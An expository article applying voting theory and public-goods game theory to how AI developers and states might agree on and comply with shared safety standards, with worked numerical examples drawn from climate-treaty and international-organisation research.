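# Collective decisions on AI safety standards when compliance is uncertain

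## Why a vote on a safety rule does not settle whether it is kept

A collective decision on AI safety standards is a choice that several AI developers or states make together about a common rule for building or deploying AI systems. The rule might require every member to let outsiders test a model before release, or to stop a training run when a model shows certain dangerous abilities. Members can decide by voting, or by talking until nobody objects. Unlike a national legislature, such a group usually has no police, courts or tax office of its own. A company or government that finds the rule too expensive may ignore it, and the others may never find out.

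Most of the theory comes from outside AI. Voting theory covers which proposals win, and the economics of public goods covers who contributes to something that benefits everyone. The literature on climate treaties has had to cover both, because there is no world government to impose emissions cuts.

### A shared danger and a costly rule

A safety standard is a rule on the development or deployment of AI that applies to every member of a group. Following one takes money and time, and part of the benefit goes to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), describes the problem this creates for rational, purely self-interested firms. One careless developer could devastate the whole industry, in the extreme case by causing a new "AI winter", a long contraction of the field while society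 rebuilt its trust in the technology. The careless firm would bear only part of that loss and its competitors most of the rest, so each firm has a reason to spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from the safety that others pay for without paying one's own share. The paper concludes that a mandate might raise the firms' own profits. Even self-interested developers can therefore want a common rule, as long as they prefer an industry in which everyone is careful to one in which nobody is.

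LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, describe adherence to voluntary AI ethics guidelines as a social dilemma, a situation in which no member has an individual incentive to cooperate even though all would do best if everyone cooperated. They cite a survey that found 84 documents with ethical principles for AI research, and another study that found such codes had virtually no effect on the behaviour of technology professionals. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count coordination failure among the conditions that make every kind of AI risk worse, and observe that it can block joint action even when everyone agrees on the problem.

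### Voting, participation and compliance

The quota is the number of yes votes that a proposal needs. Under simple majority rule, it is just over half. A qualified majority is a higher quota that is still short of unanimity. Under a unanimity rule, each member has a veto. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) gives most legislation as an example of simple majority rule, amendments to the United States Constitution as an example of a two-thirds quota, and Quaker meetings as an example of unanimity. Some bodies also give their members votes of unequal weight.

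Passing a proposal does not settle whom it covers. Participation means agreeing to come under the rule. Compliance means doing what the rule requires once the group has adopted it, and a member can participate without complying. A recent declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, illustrates the difference. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have backed it. The companies promised to permit some independent testing of their models and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. These facts concern participation. On compliance, BetaKit could report only that nobody yet knew how the commitments would be enforced.

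### What voters want when one rule binds them all

The result most directly relevant to votes of this kind concerns carbon dioxide emissions. When governments negotiate a separate emission limit for each country, each government wants a lenient limit for itself, because a strict one costs it money and mostly benefits people elsewhere. Weitzman (2014), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, argued for negotiating a single minimum carbon price instead, with each country keeping its own revenue. A higher price still costs each country more, but it also makes every other country cut its emissions, which gives each government a reason to support a higher price.

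To see what a vote would produce, Weitzman (2015), in *Voting on Prices vs. Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly*, imagined an assembly that sets the price by majority, with votes in proportion to population. In his model the benefit of lower emissions is linear, and the cost of cutting them is quadratic, so that each further cut costs more than the one before. A self-interested member acting alone would cut until one more ton cost as much as that ton was worth to the member itself. A member voting on a common price sets the same private cost against the benefit of a cut by everybody. With *m* members, the price that member *i* likes best is

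*P*ᵢ = *m* × *b*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is the member's own benefit from one ton less. The best price for the group as a whole is *m* times the mean of the *b*'s. The price that wins the vote is *m* times their median, the value with half the voters above it and half below. Majority rule therefore comes as close to the best outcome as the median is to the mean.

The median wins because each of Weitzman's voters has one favourite price and likes other prices less the further they are from it. Without preferences of that shape, a majority vote may have no stable winner. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* gives the classic example, which Condorcet discovered in the 1780s. Smith ranks three levels of public spending low, medium, high; Jones ranks them medium, high, low; Fudd ranks them high, low, medium. Low then beats medium, medium beats high, and high beats low, each by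 two votes to one, so the result depends on when the voting stops. This happens because Fudd prefers both extremes to the middle. An AI standard that bundles testing, security and disclosure could easily produce voters like Fudd, so Weitzman's result may not fully apply to AI.

In a later, more general version, *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017), Weitzman proved that each selfish voter favours the price that would be best for the world if everyone else had the same costs and damages as that voter. He called this the "partial golden rule". If a given price burdens one member twice as much as the average member, that member wants a price half as high, other things being equal. Weitzman also reported a rough calculation by Matthew Kotchen in which the majority price was $51 per ton of carbon dioxide and the best price was $40. He thought the difference was smaller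 than the measurement error, which is hard to dispute because published estimates of the best price run from under $10 to over $100.

Weitzman's model concerns what members vote for, and it assumes that every nation imposes whatever price the assembly picks. He credits the uniform price with a "built-in self-enforcing mechanism", but because the model assumes compliance, nothing in it is self-enforcing in the usual sense, which is that each member does better by complying than by breaking the agreement, with no outside authority involved. He wrote in his conclusion that a binding agreement needs some serious mechanism to induce participation and compliance, and he suggested outside audits of national tax books and tariffs on imports from countries that did not comply.

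### Five developers and one vote

A small example with the same structure as Weitzman's model puts numbers on the gap. Five developers, A to E, each choose a safety level *s*. Level *s* costs the developer 5*s*². Everyone benefits from everyone's safety, so developer *i* receives *b*ᵢ times the sum of all five levels:

payoff of *i* = *b*ᵢ × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅) − 5*s*ᵢ²

The value of *b* is 1 for A and B, 2 for C, 3 for D and 8 for E. E might be the company with the most to lose if an accident anywhere turned the public against AI.

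Without a rule, a developer that raises its level slightly gains *b*ᵢ and loses 10*s*ᵢ per unit. It raises its level until the two are equal, at *s*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ/10. A and B choose 0.1, C chooses 0.2, D 0.3 and E 0.8. The levels add up to 1.5, with more than half from E.

Suppose the five developers instead vote on one level for all of them. Raising it by a unit lifts five levels at once, so it is worth 5*b*ᵢ to developer *i*, while the marginal cost to each is still 10*s*. The favourite levels become 0.5 for A and B, 1 for C, 1.5 for D and 4 for E, each five times what the developer would choose alone. C is the median voter, and level 1 beats every other level because A, B and C prefer it to anything higher, and C, D and E prefer it to anything lower. This is below the level that maximises the total payoff, 1.5, because the median of the *b*'s is 2 and the mean is 3. The vote still raises the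 total payoff from 18.55 to 50, out of a possible 56.25.

| Developer | *b* | Level chosen alone | Payoff with no rule | Payoff if all keep level 1 | Change | Gain from secretly breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 0 | −1.45 | 4.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 0 | −1.45 | 4.05 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 2.80 | 5 | +2.20 | 3.20 |
| D | 3 | 0.3 | 4.05 | 10 | +5.95 | 2.45 |
| E | 8 | 0.8 | 8.80 | 35 | +26.20 | 0.20 |

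Level 1 also beats having no rule, by three votes to two. C, D and E gain from it, while A and B each lose 1.45. The rule gives A and B benefits of 5 each but also a burden of 5, whereas without it they benefited largely from E's efforts with almost no burden of their own. A quota of four votes or a unanimity requirement would have blocked the rule. No uniform level could pass under either, since even at 0.5, the level they prefer, A and B would get 1.25 each, less than the 1.45 they have without a rule. Weitzman had a similar worry about the United Nations climate talks, where he thought the custom of near-unanimous consensus made significant progress virtually impossible.

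The last column of the table gives what each developer gains by secretly returning to the level it would choose alone while the other four keep the rule. When A drops from 1 to 0.1, it saves 4.95 in costs and loses 0.9 in benefits, a net gain of 4.05. E has much more at stake in the total, but it also gains, saving 1.8 and losing 1.6. So C, D and E have voted for a rule that each of them has a reason to break. They are not confused, and they may have voted sincerely. C's vote affects all five safety levels together, but its later decision whether to comply changes only its own level, so C again compares the full cost of its effort with its own share of the benefit. The force that Weitzman identified affects the vote but not the decision to comply. Repeated dealings among the same developers can give them a reason to comply that is absent from this single round.

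### Who wins, who accepts, who complies

Winning the vote, accepting the result and keeping the rule are therefore separate matters. In the example, Level 1 wins the vote. C, D and E have reason to accept it, provided they expect the others to keep it, while A and B would rather stay outside if the group lets them. If there is only one round and nobody monitors compliance, no developer has a reason to keep the rule after the vote.

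E could in principle pay A and B to accept, since its gain of 26.2 is about nine times their combined loss of 2.9. Weitzman allowed that such payments might help, but he expected bargaining over them to bring back the self-interested haggling that a single price was supposed to avoid. A payment for signing also doesn't make compliance afterwards any more likely.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had trouble with both participation and compliance. Rich countries negotiated emission cuts that the treaty described as legally binding, but the United States then refused to ratify it and Canada later pulled out. The treaty had no mechanism to enforce compliance among the countries that stayed because, in Weitzman's reading, the parties did not really want one. He described their compliance as "at best spotty".

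Compliance can also come months after acceptance. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September 2026. The companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

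A yes vote is not good evidence that the voter means to comply. Suppose A and B plan to break the rule and expect C, D and E to keep it. A and B would then receive 3.15 each instead of 1.45, so they vote in favour. If C expects them to break the rule but intends to comply itself, it would receive 1.4 instead of 2.8, so it votes against. D and E still gain, so they vote in favour. The rule passes by four votes to one, a wider margin than before, but the total payoff is 32.9, compared with 50 if everyone complied.

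### Two kinds of doubt

Compliance is uncertain when members cannot be sure that others will keep the rule, or cannot be sure that anyone will notice a violation. In a passage from 1739 that Weitzman quotes, David Hume described a case with neither doubt. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each easily knows the other's mind and sees that the whole project will fail if he does not do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not reach such an agreement, since "each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expence".

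Doubt about the others' intentions makes no difference to a purely selfish member of the five-developer group, whose best level is *b*ᵢ/10 whatever the others do. But it matters a great deal to a more decent member, which will keep the rule as long as doing so leaves it better off than having no rule. Suppose all five developers know that A and B will cheat. C would get 1.4 by complying, against 2.8 without a rule, so C gives up. D would then get 2.2 by complying, against 4.05 without a rule, so D gives up too. That leaves E with 8.6 against 8.8, so E also gives up. The group is back where it started, even though three of its members were willing to comply.

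Beliefs about others also matter when safety depends on reaching a threshold. In the model of LaCroix and Mohseni, cooperation succeeds only if enough members of a group contribute; otherwise, everyone risks losing part of what they have. Suppose a group of ten needs six contributors. Each member starts with 1 and gives up 0.1 by contributing, and if the group fails, everyone loses 0.5 on average. A member who expects exactly five others to contribute should join them, because doing so raises what the member can expect to keep from 0.5 to 0.9. A member who expects any other number would give up 0.1 without changing the outcome. From simulations with groups of up to 20, LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that cooperation has better prospects in small groups where members give up little by contributing and the perceived risk of failure is high. However, they assume in a footnote that members who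 say they will cooperate do so, which limits what can be learned about promises from the model.

Doubt about detection is a separate problem, because a developer may know exactly what its rivals intend and still wonder whether anyone would notice if it skipped a test. The deterrent is then the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the five-developer example, a penalty of 5 exceeds every figure in the last column of the table, so it would deter all five from cheating if detection were certain. If the chance of detection is one in two, the expected penalty is only 2.5, which is still enough to deter D and E, but A, B and C would gain by cheating.

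## When majority rule can work without an enforcer

Developers that agree on one safety rule will probably have to agree on others later. A member that loses today's vote may then comply because it wants the others to comply when it wins. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) examines when this motive is strong enough. In standard voting models, which assume that the losers of a vote carry out the decision, unanimity is rarely the best rule. Maggi and Morelli dropped that assumption to explain why NATO requires unanimity, and why the World Trade Organization does so when it makes rules. They found that majority rule can work if members care enough about future decisions, but that unanimity is best if they care little about them.

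### A single vote

In Maggi and Morelli's model, each of *N* members decides whether to join an action. Each receives a benefit *B* if all of them join, and nobody receives anything if even one stays out. Their example is an economic union that raises its common tariff, where one member that keeps the old tariff can undo the change for everybody. A rule against publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model has a similar structure, since a single publication undoes everyone else's restraint.

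Joining costs a member either θL, which is less than *B*, or θH, which is more. Low-cost members want the action and high-cost members don't. Each member knows only its own cost, so the group votes first. The votes are not binding. A yes vote signals that the member's cost is low, and a no vote signals that it is high.

Suppose *k* members have low costs. The action benefits the group by *NB* in total and costs it *k*θL + (*N* − *k*)θH. The benefit is at least as large as the cost when *k* reaches

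q* = ⌈N(θH − B)/(θH − θL)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is the quota that members would choose if they didn't yet know which side of future issues they would be on and could count on an enforcer. It is higher when opponents lose more from the action. Maggi and Morelli concentrate on cases where it lies above one half and below unanimity.

Without an enforcer, the quota fails in a single round. An outvoted member that joins bears a cost of θH and gains only *B*, so it stays out and the action fails. The others foresee this and stay out too. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no member gains by departing alone. In the best one, all members vote honestly and act only if every vote is yes. No member has a reason to lie, because a low-cost member that voted no would block an action it wants, and a high-cost member would gain nothing by voting yes.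 In a bad equilibrium, members ignore the votes and never act. No member can improve on that alone, because one participant achieves nothing.

Unanimity therefore needs coordination but no enforcement. However, a group that requires unanimity seldom acts. If each of seven members is equally likely to be for or against, independently of the others, the group will agree to act about once in 128 votes.

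### Repeated votes

Suppose the group faces a new issue, with new costs, in every round. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a member values the next round compared with this one. The members agree to act whenever the yes votes reach the quota. If anyone who should join stays out, they permanently stop acting together.

An outvoted member saves θH − *B* by staying out. In return, it loses the value of all later cooperation. Call the average value to one member *U* per round. The lost rounds are worth δ*U* + δ²*U* + δ³*U* and so on, which adds up to δ*U*/(1 − δ). The member complies only if

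θH − B ≤ δU/(1 − δ)

Maggi and Morelli illustrate the efficient quota with two members for whom *B* is 1, θL is 0.5 and θH is 1.2. When the two disagree, the action gives the supporter 0.5 and takes 0.2 from the opponent, a joint gain of 0.3, so one yes vote should be enough. (One vote out of two is not a majority, but the opponent is in the same position as an outvoted minority.) Suppose that each member's cost is equally likely to be high or low. A quarter of the time both want the action and each gains 0.5. Half the time they disagree and the average gain is 0.15, and in the remaining quarter nothing happens. *U* is therefore 0.2. The opponent also saves 0.2 by staying out, so δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 1, which means the discount factor δ must be at least 0.5. If θH is 1.3, the opponent saves 0.3 by staying out and *U* is only 0.175, so the discount factor must be at least 0.63.

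These figures depend on a harsh punishment. After a breach, the two members would have to reject even actions they both want, so they would be tempted to resume cooperating. Suppose they returned to unanimity instead, which is worth 0.125 per round. With θH at 1.2, the offender would then lose only 0.075 per round rather than 0.2, so the discount factor would have to be at least 0.73. Maggi and Morelli recognized this problem and suggested that a larger group could expel the offender and continue without it. The offender would still lose all its gains from cooperation, while the others would lose little.

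A larger group also shows what happens when members try to compromise between majority rule and unanimity. With seven members, even odds, *B* = 1, θL = 0.5 and θH = 1.5, the efficient quota is four.

| Quota | Chance that the group acts | Value per member per round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.078 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.059 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.023 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.004 | any |

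A quota of five or six is no easier to sustain than a bare majority, even though it overrides fewer members. Each outvoted member still saves 0.5 by staying out, and it has less to lose because the group acts less often. The saving disappears only at a quota of seven, where nobody is ever outvoted. Maggi and Morelli therefore conclude that a group should use either the efficient quota or unanimity, and nothing in between.

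The discount factor depends on more than patience. It is lower if a government may fall before the next decision, and higher if decisions are frequent. In the seven-member group, a factor of 0.86 between monthly votes is equivalent to about 0.18 over a year. Members of an organisation that votes often can therefore be fairly short-sighted and still keep to majority decisions, provided that each decision matters as much as it would if votes were less frequent.

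The published article, Maggi and Morelli (2006) in the *American Economic Review*, has the same central result as the working paper: an organisation without outside enforcement adopts unanimity under certain conditions and majority rule under others. The working paper covered only rules that do not depend on what members did in earlier votes. Caro-Burnett (2020) reports in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* that the published article supports this restriction with a proof that, when identical members are treated equally, an arrangement with the same expected payoff in every round can do as well as any other. The more detailed results below are from the working paper.

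### Agreement, stakes, side payments and growth

Maggi and Morelli found that majority rule is easier to sustain among members who think alike, even though such members would seldom block one another under unanimity. When members are more likely to agree on future issues, the group is worth more to each of them and they would lose more if it broke down, so majority rule is sustainable at lower discount factors. If the two members in the example disagree on one issue in ten instead of one in two, *U* rises from 0.2 to 0.24, and the required discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

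But this result depends on the harsh punishment. Suppose again that a breach only sends the two members back to unanimity. Unanimity works well for people who nearly always agree, so the offender loses very little, and the required discount factor rises from 0.73 to 0.93. Like-mindedness therefore makes majority rule harder to sustain in a group that would keep cooperating whenever everyone is in favour.

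Majority rule is harder to sustain when the stakes are high, because an outvoted member gains more by breaking a rule that hurts it badly, while the future cooperation it puts at risk is the same whatever the issue. For intermediate discount factors, the best arrangement is unanimity on sensitive issues and majority rule on technical ones. For example, if θH is 1.4 on half of the two members' issues and 1.2 on the others, then with a discount factor between about 0.55 and 0.70, one yes vote can settle the issues at 1.2, but those at 1.4 need two. Maggi and Morelli see this pattern in the European Union, which decides most matters by majority but requires unanimity on foreign policy and the admission of new members. A group of AI developers could similarly use a majority vote for the format of incident reports and require unanimity to halt a training run. But the decisions that matter most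 for safety are probably expensive for developers, so they would tend to need unanimity.

Side payments help up to a point. If the supporter in the two-member example pays the opponent 0.1 after each action on which they disagreed, the opponent's loss from joining shrinks to 0.1, and the required discount factor drops from 0.5 to one third. But the supporter must also be willing to pay once it has what it wanted. Below one third, the supporter would not honour a payment large enough to satisfy the opponent. A generous payment also tempts supporters to vote no and collect it. Maggi and Morelli prove more generally that payments widen the range of discount factors at which majority rule can work, but that a sufficiently impatient group must still use unanimity.

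Maggi and Morelli also let the group grow, with current members deciding how many new candidates to admit. Since members can always refuse, the arrival of candidates never makes the group less valuable to them. If the benefit of acting together rises enough with size, a group with an intermediate discount factor starts with unanimity and later switches permanently to majority rule. The International Organization for Standardization made this change in the 1970s, as has the European Union in several policy areas. Maggi and Morelli found it hard to think of an organisation that had gone the other way. They also predict that organisations governed by unanimity tend to be smaller, although their proof only covers cases where each member is independently as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, and where benefits don't fall as the group grows. The model assumes that candidates have the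 same prospects as existing members, but a new developer that already dislikes the group's rules could make majority rule harder to sustain.

### Rules that work without everyone

Few safety standards become worthless as soon as one member breaks them. If six of seven developers test their models properly, the public is safer than if none do. Maggi and Morelli also considered actions of this kind, whose benefit grows with the number of participants. In a single round, the best equilibrium is a coalition of the willing, in which the members who vote yes act and the rest stay out, provided enough vote yes to make acting worthwhile for them. When votes are repeated and members are patient enough, the group can also require everyone to join once the yes votes reach a second, higher quota. If members are less patient, with a discount factor below a critical value, only the coalition of the willing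 is possible. That is still better than requiring unanimity, since one opponent can't stop everyone else.

The extension assumes that members who stay out get no benefit. That was roughly true of Britain and the euro, the working paper's example, but safety from AI accidents also benefits those who did nothing to provide it. Maggi and Morelli made the assumption to keep free-riding by supporters out of the model. They note that their results still hold if only a little of the benefit spills over, or if supporters' costs are small enough. Neither condition is true of the five developers described earlier. Even those that voted for the rule gained by breaking it.

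*Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev, 2013) studies non-binding votes on actions that affect all members, whether or not they contribute. Members who oppose an action can spend resources to stop it. The main example has 20 members with one unit of resources each. The action requires 11 units more than its opponents spend against it. If it goes ahead, each supporter gains 3 and each opponent loses 3, so it benefits the group as a whole if at least 12 members support it.

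In a coalition of the willing, only the members that vote yes have to contribute, so a supporter can vote no and still benefit. The others can't punish this because they can't tell such a supporter from a real opponent. The only remedy is to raise the quota, which gives each supporter more reason to think its vote will be needed. This can push the quota well above 12, and useful actions then fail. If everyone has to contribute, supporters have no reason to vote no, and the quota can stay at 12. But outvoted members must then contribute to something they oppose, which requires a higher discount factor than a coalition of the willing with the same quota. Even when each member had a three in four chance of being a supporter, both arrangements needed a discount factor of around 0.8.

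Schneider and Slantchev also disagree with Maggi and Morelli about what impatient groups should do. Unanimity is safe in Maggi and Morelli's model because the action fails if any member stays out. If a large coalition can act alone, one no vote may not stop it, and opponents may then spend resources fighting it.

### Weaker rules and unequal members

Maggi and Morelli's choice between the efficient quota and unanimity is so stark partly because the group must act fully or not at all. Caro-Burnett allows the group to act at any strength between zero and full, with costs and benefits in proportion. An outvoted member then gains less by staying out, and some cooperation beyond unanimity is possible at any discount factor above zero. In the two-member example, a discount factor of 0.4 is too low for the full rule, but the members can still act at full strength when they agree and at about 56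 per cent strength when they disagree. At a discount factor of 0.2, they can sustain 17 per cent strength when they disagree.

For AI standards, a weaker rule might require fewer tests or cover fewer models. It probably would not deliver a proportional share of the safety, because a partial security measure may provide no protection.

Caro-Burnett's members also differ in what they gain and lose. He attributes the improvement on unanimity to these differences, but the two-member calculation shows that identical members can achieve it too if they can act at partial strength. Differences matter more when the action is all or nothing, because identical members then have only Maggi and Morelli's two options. If some members are more tempted to leave than others, the less tempted can sometimes accept less say so that the more tempted stay. The resulting voting weights change from issue to issue,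 which Caro-Burnett uses to explain why seats on the United Nations Security Council rotate.

He assumes, however, that every member would gain on average even from an organisation in which it had no say. Without this assumption, some members may be better off outside, and the group has to get them to join before compliance becomes an issue.

### Voting against one's own interest

In Maggi and Morelli's model, members vote honestly but might not comply with the result. In *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich, 2023), a proposal that passes automatically applies to everyone, but members may vote for proposals that hurt them because they expect the others to return the favour. Macé and Treibich (2024) call this "intertemporal logrolling" in a later version, *Repeated Majority Voting*.

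Their example has three members and two kinds of proposal, which bring the members different payoffs each time:

- Type A is worth 5 to one member, 1 to another and −3 to the third.
- Type B is worth 5 to one member and −1 to each of the others.

Every proposal is worth 1 per member on average, so the group does best if it accepts them all. If members simply voted for their own interests, unanimity would block everything, while simple majority would pass type A and block type B. Under unanimity, members can keep accepting every proposal if the discount factor is at least 0.75, because the member who loses 3 must be willing to vote yes. Under simple majority, only the members who lose 1 need persuading, yet the required discount factor is higher, at 0.83, if type A makes up 80 per cent of proposals. If cooperation broke down under majority rule, members would still pass most of the good proposals,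 so they have less reason to keep cooperating than under unanimity, where a breakdown would block every proposal.

This reverses part of Maggi and Morelli's advice. In the simplified version of Macé and Treibich's model, the least patient groups should use simple majority, because each proposal that passes takes effect anyway. Higher quotas become attractive only at intermediate discount factors, where unanimity is sometimes the best rule. The two models differ on whether the losers have to obey. A body whose members can ignore its decisions should therefore be wary of copying a voting rule from a body whose decisions are binding.

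Macé and Treibich also find that unanimous votes can become more common as members' preferences grow more diverse. A unanimous vote for an AI standard would then be a poor guide to how many voters wanted the standard.

### Permanent losers, few votes and the race for a lead

In these models, an outvoted member complies because it expects to win some later votes. AI developers, however, may be able to predict which side they will be on. A company that publishes its model weights will probably oppose every restriction on publishing them, and one that is behind its rivals may object to each rule that slows it down. Schneider and Slantchev note that if preferences persist for several rounds, the losers stay on the losing side longer, so cooperation needs a higher discount factor. If preferences are permanent, there may be no discount factor high enough.

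A and B, the two dissenters among the five developers, are better off without the rule, so the threat of a breakdown doesn't deter them. However much they value the future, they won't comply without compensation. C would comply without it at discount factors of 0.59 and above, and D at 0.29 and above. A and B must be paid each round, and only after they have complied. At a discount factor of 0.9, each would need at least 1.71 per round. Of this, 1.45 matches what they would get after a breakdown, and the rest outweighs the one-time gain from cheating. E could still afford to pay them both. This assumes that the others find out when someone cheats.

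A member that opposes a long-lasting standard can become a permanent loser, even if nobody could have predicted the sides before the vote. In Maggi and Morelli's model, a member that loses one vote faces a new issue in the next period. But if the group votes once and the rule then applies for years, a member that opposed it bears the same burden in every period. Schneider and Slantchev acknowledge that their model leaves out this case. A group that reviews its standards often, or decides on many separate ones, is closer to the situation in which majority rule can work.

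There may also be too few votes. If members know which vote is the last, they can't enforce a majority decision in that round, but they can still act on a unanimous one. The threat to withhold that cooperation gives them only a little leverage over one another in earlier rounds. In the seven-member group, an outvoted member saves 0.5 by staying out, and a unanimous action is worth 0.5 to each member but happens only once in 128 votes on average. Even without discounting, the group couldn't enforce a majority decision unless at least 128 more votes were still to come.

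Schneider and Slantchev propose a way to cooperate that doesn't depend on the future. Members deposit money with a neutral agent before they know what the next issue will be. If the yes votes reach the quota, the agent spends the money on the action, and otherwise it returns the deposits minus a fee. In the 20-member example, with a quota of 12 and a fee of half a per cent, each member would have to deposit about 68 per cent of its resources. The action costs 55 per cent, but the fund must also be large enough to overcome the remaining opponents. Even so, this beats no cooperation when members are likely enough to be supporters. AI developers could pay for model testing in this way. They couldn't use it for a rule that requires restraint, because no agent can refrain from a training run on a developer's behalf. A developer that already expects to lose the vote would also have little reason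 to pay the deposit.

The most serious difficulty is that a member that breaks the rules might no longer need the others. Caro-Burnett shows how to model this by giving each member its own payoff after cooperation ends. The higher this payoff, the harder it is to keep the member in the group. Suppose breaking a safety rule gives one of the two members a one in five chance of a lasting lead over the other, worth 1 in every later round. That chance is worth 0.2 per round, the same as the cooperation the member gives up. Greater patience no longer helps, because a member that cares more about future cooperation also cares more about a future lead.

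Maggi and Morelli expected that members with less to lose from a break-up would need a veto, even where the others accept majority rule. A veto would protect a leading developer from rules it opposes, but the developer could still vote for a rule and break it later, once it could take the lead.

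## When developers or states can refuse to take part

A developer that tests nothing still benefits when its rivals test their models carefully, so it may want a safety standard to exist but prefer not to join it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, analysed this problem for environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. In his theory, an agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He later developed the theory in the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

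### Why a fifth member leaves and a fourth stays

Suppose ten developers are considering a standard. Each member that complies loses 3.5 and gives all ten developers, itself included, a benefit of 1 each. If *n* members comply, each of them gets *n* − 3.5, and each of the other developers gets *n*.

A member that stops complying saves 3.5 and loses only 1, whatever the others do. Without an agreement, nobody complies and everybody gets 0. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In *International Cooperation*, Barrett (1999) saw at least some of its features in tuna fishing, the pollution of the Black Sea and the protection of the ozone layer.

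If all ten comply, each gets 6.5, so all ten would vote for a rule that bound everyone. But suppose each member can decide whether to sign, and the signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group. Three signatories wouldn't comply, because each would get −0.5 by doing so, but four would, because each would get 0.5.

| Signatories | Payoff of each signatory | Payoff of each outsider | What a signatory would get by leaving |
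|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

With five signatories, each gets 1.5. If one leaves, the other four still find it worthwhile to comply, and the one that left gets 4. With four signatories, a departure leaves only three, who stop complying, so the one that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. None of the six outsiders wants to join the four, because its payoff would drop from 4 to 1.5. Four is therefore the only size at which the agreement achieves anything and nobody wants to change sides. (The agreement may also never start, since nobody gains by being the only one to sign.)

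The total payoff is 26, which is 40 per cent of the 65 available. The share would be 80 per cent in a group of five and only 4 per cent in a group of 100, because there are four signatories whatever the size of the group. Barrett likewise concluded that when many countries share a resource, an agreement can do little better than no agreement.

High participation is not necessarily a good sign either. If complying cost 8.5 instead of 3.5, nine of the ten would sign, because a group of only eight would lose by complying. The nine would achieve 90 per cent of the possible total, but that total would be only 15. If complying cost 1.5, only two would sign, although the possible total would be 85.

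The four signatories could pay a fifth to join. Each of them would gain 1 from its compliance, a total of 4, and the fifth would need only 2.5 to offset its loss from joining. However, each of the original four could then leave and receive 4, since the remaining four would keep complying. The payment therefore works only if the original four can commit to staying.

All this assumes that signatories comply. If one of the four signatories openly leaves, it ends up with 0, but if it secretly cheats while the others comply, it gets 3. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) accordingly argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance.

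### Punishments that members would rather cancel

Repeated dealings can deter cheating if the members would carry out the punishment they threaten. Suppose all ten members threaten to stop complying forever after a single breach. A cheater then gains 2.5 once and loses 6.5 in every later round, so a discount factor of 0.28 is enough to deter it. But this is the same harsh punishment as in Maggi and Morelli's model, and the members would again be tempted to cancel it. Barrett's second model therefore repeats the game infinitely and requires the agreement to be renegotiation-proof, which means that the members would not agree to cancel a punishment when it came due.

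One possible punishment is for the offender to comply alone for one round while the other signatories stop complying. Each of the others then gets 1. In a group of four, this is more than the usual 0.5, so they have no reason to cancel the punishment. In a group of five, they would normally get 1.5 each, so they would rather forgive the offender. The largest group this punishment can sustain is therefore four again. Even then, the discount factor must be at least 0.83, because the offender has to accept a loss of 2.5 for the sake of later rounds.

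A milder punishment could keep all ten members cooperating at the same discount factor. Suppose only three members punish an offender by not complying for a round. Each of the three gets 7 instead of 6.5, so they are glad to do it, but the offender and the six members who did nothing wrong each get 3.5. Those six will want to call off the punishment, and it deters cheating only if they can't persuade the other three.

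### Clauses that make every member decisive

A minimum participation clause lets an agreement take effect only once enough members have joined. If the ten developers set the minimum at ten, each is in the same position as the fourth signatory, because the agreement does not take effect if any one of them refuses. A developer that refuses then gets 0 instead of benefiting from the other nine's efforts, whereas it would get 6.5 by joining.

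A lower number can work too, but members then compete to stay outside. With the clause set at seven, each signatory gets 3.5 and each of the three outsiders gets 7, so all ten would like to be among the three. A clause set at ten removes that competition, but it lets one real opponent block the agreement. If complying cost one member 11, that member would lose by joining even if everyone else complied, and a clause set at ten would leave all ten with nothing. A clause set at nine would give the other nine 5.5 each.

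Whether the clause works also depends on what members expect to happen if someone refuses. Suppose one of the ten stays out. The remaining nine can let the agreement lapse and get 0, or they can drop the clause, comply anyway and get 5.5 each, so they have an obvious reason to drop it. The tenth member gets 6.5 by joining, but 9 by refusing if the others go ahead. It therefore refuses if it thinks the chance that they will go ahead is above 72 per cent.

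Whether a member refuses also depends on how many others would go ahead without it. A member that refuses gets 1 for each other member that complies, so it does better than the 6.5 from full participation only if at least seven others comply. If members expected the stable coalition of four to form after the clause failed, a member that refused would get at most 4, so all ten would join.

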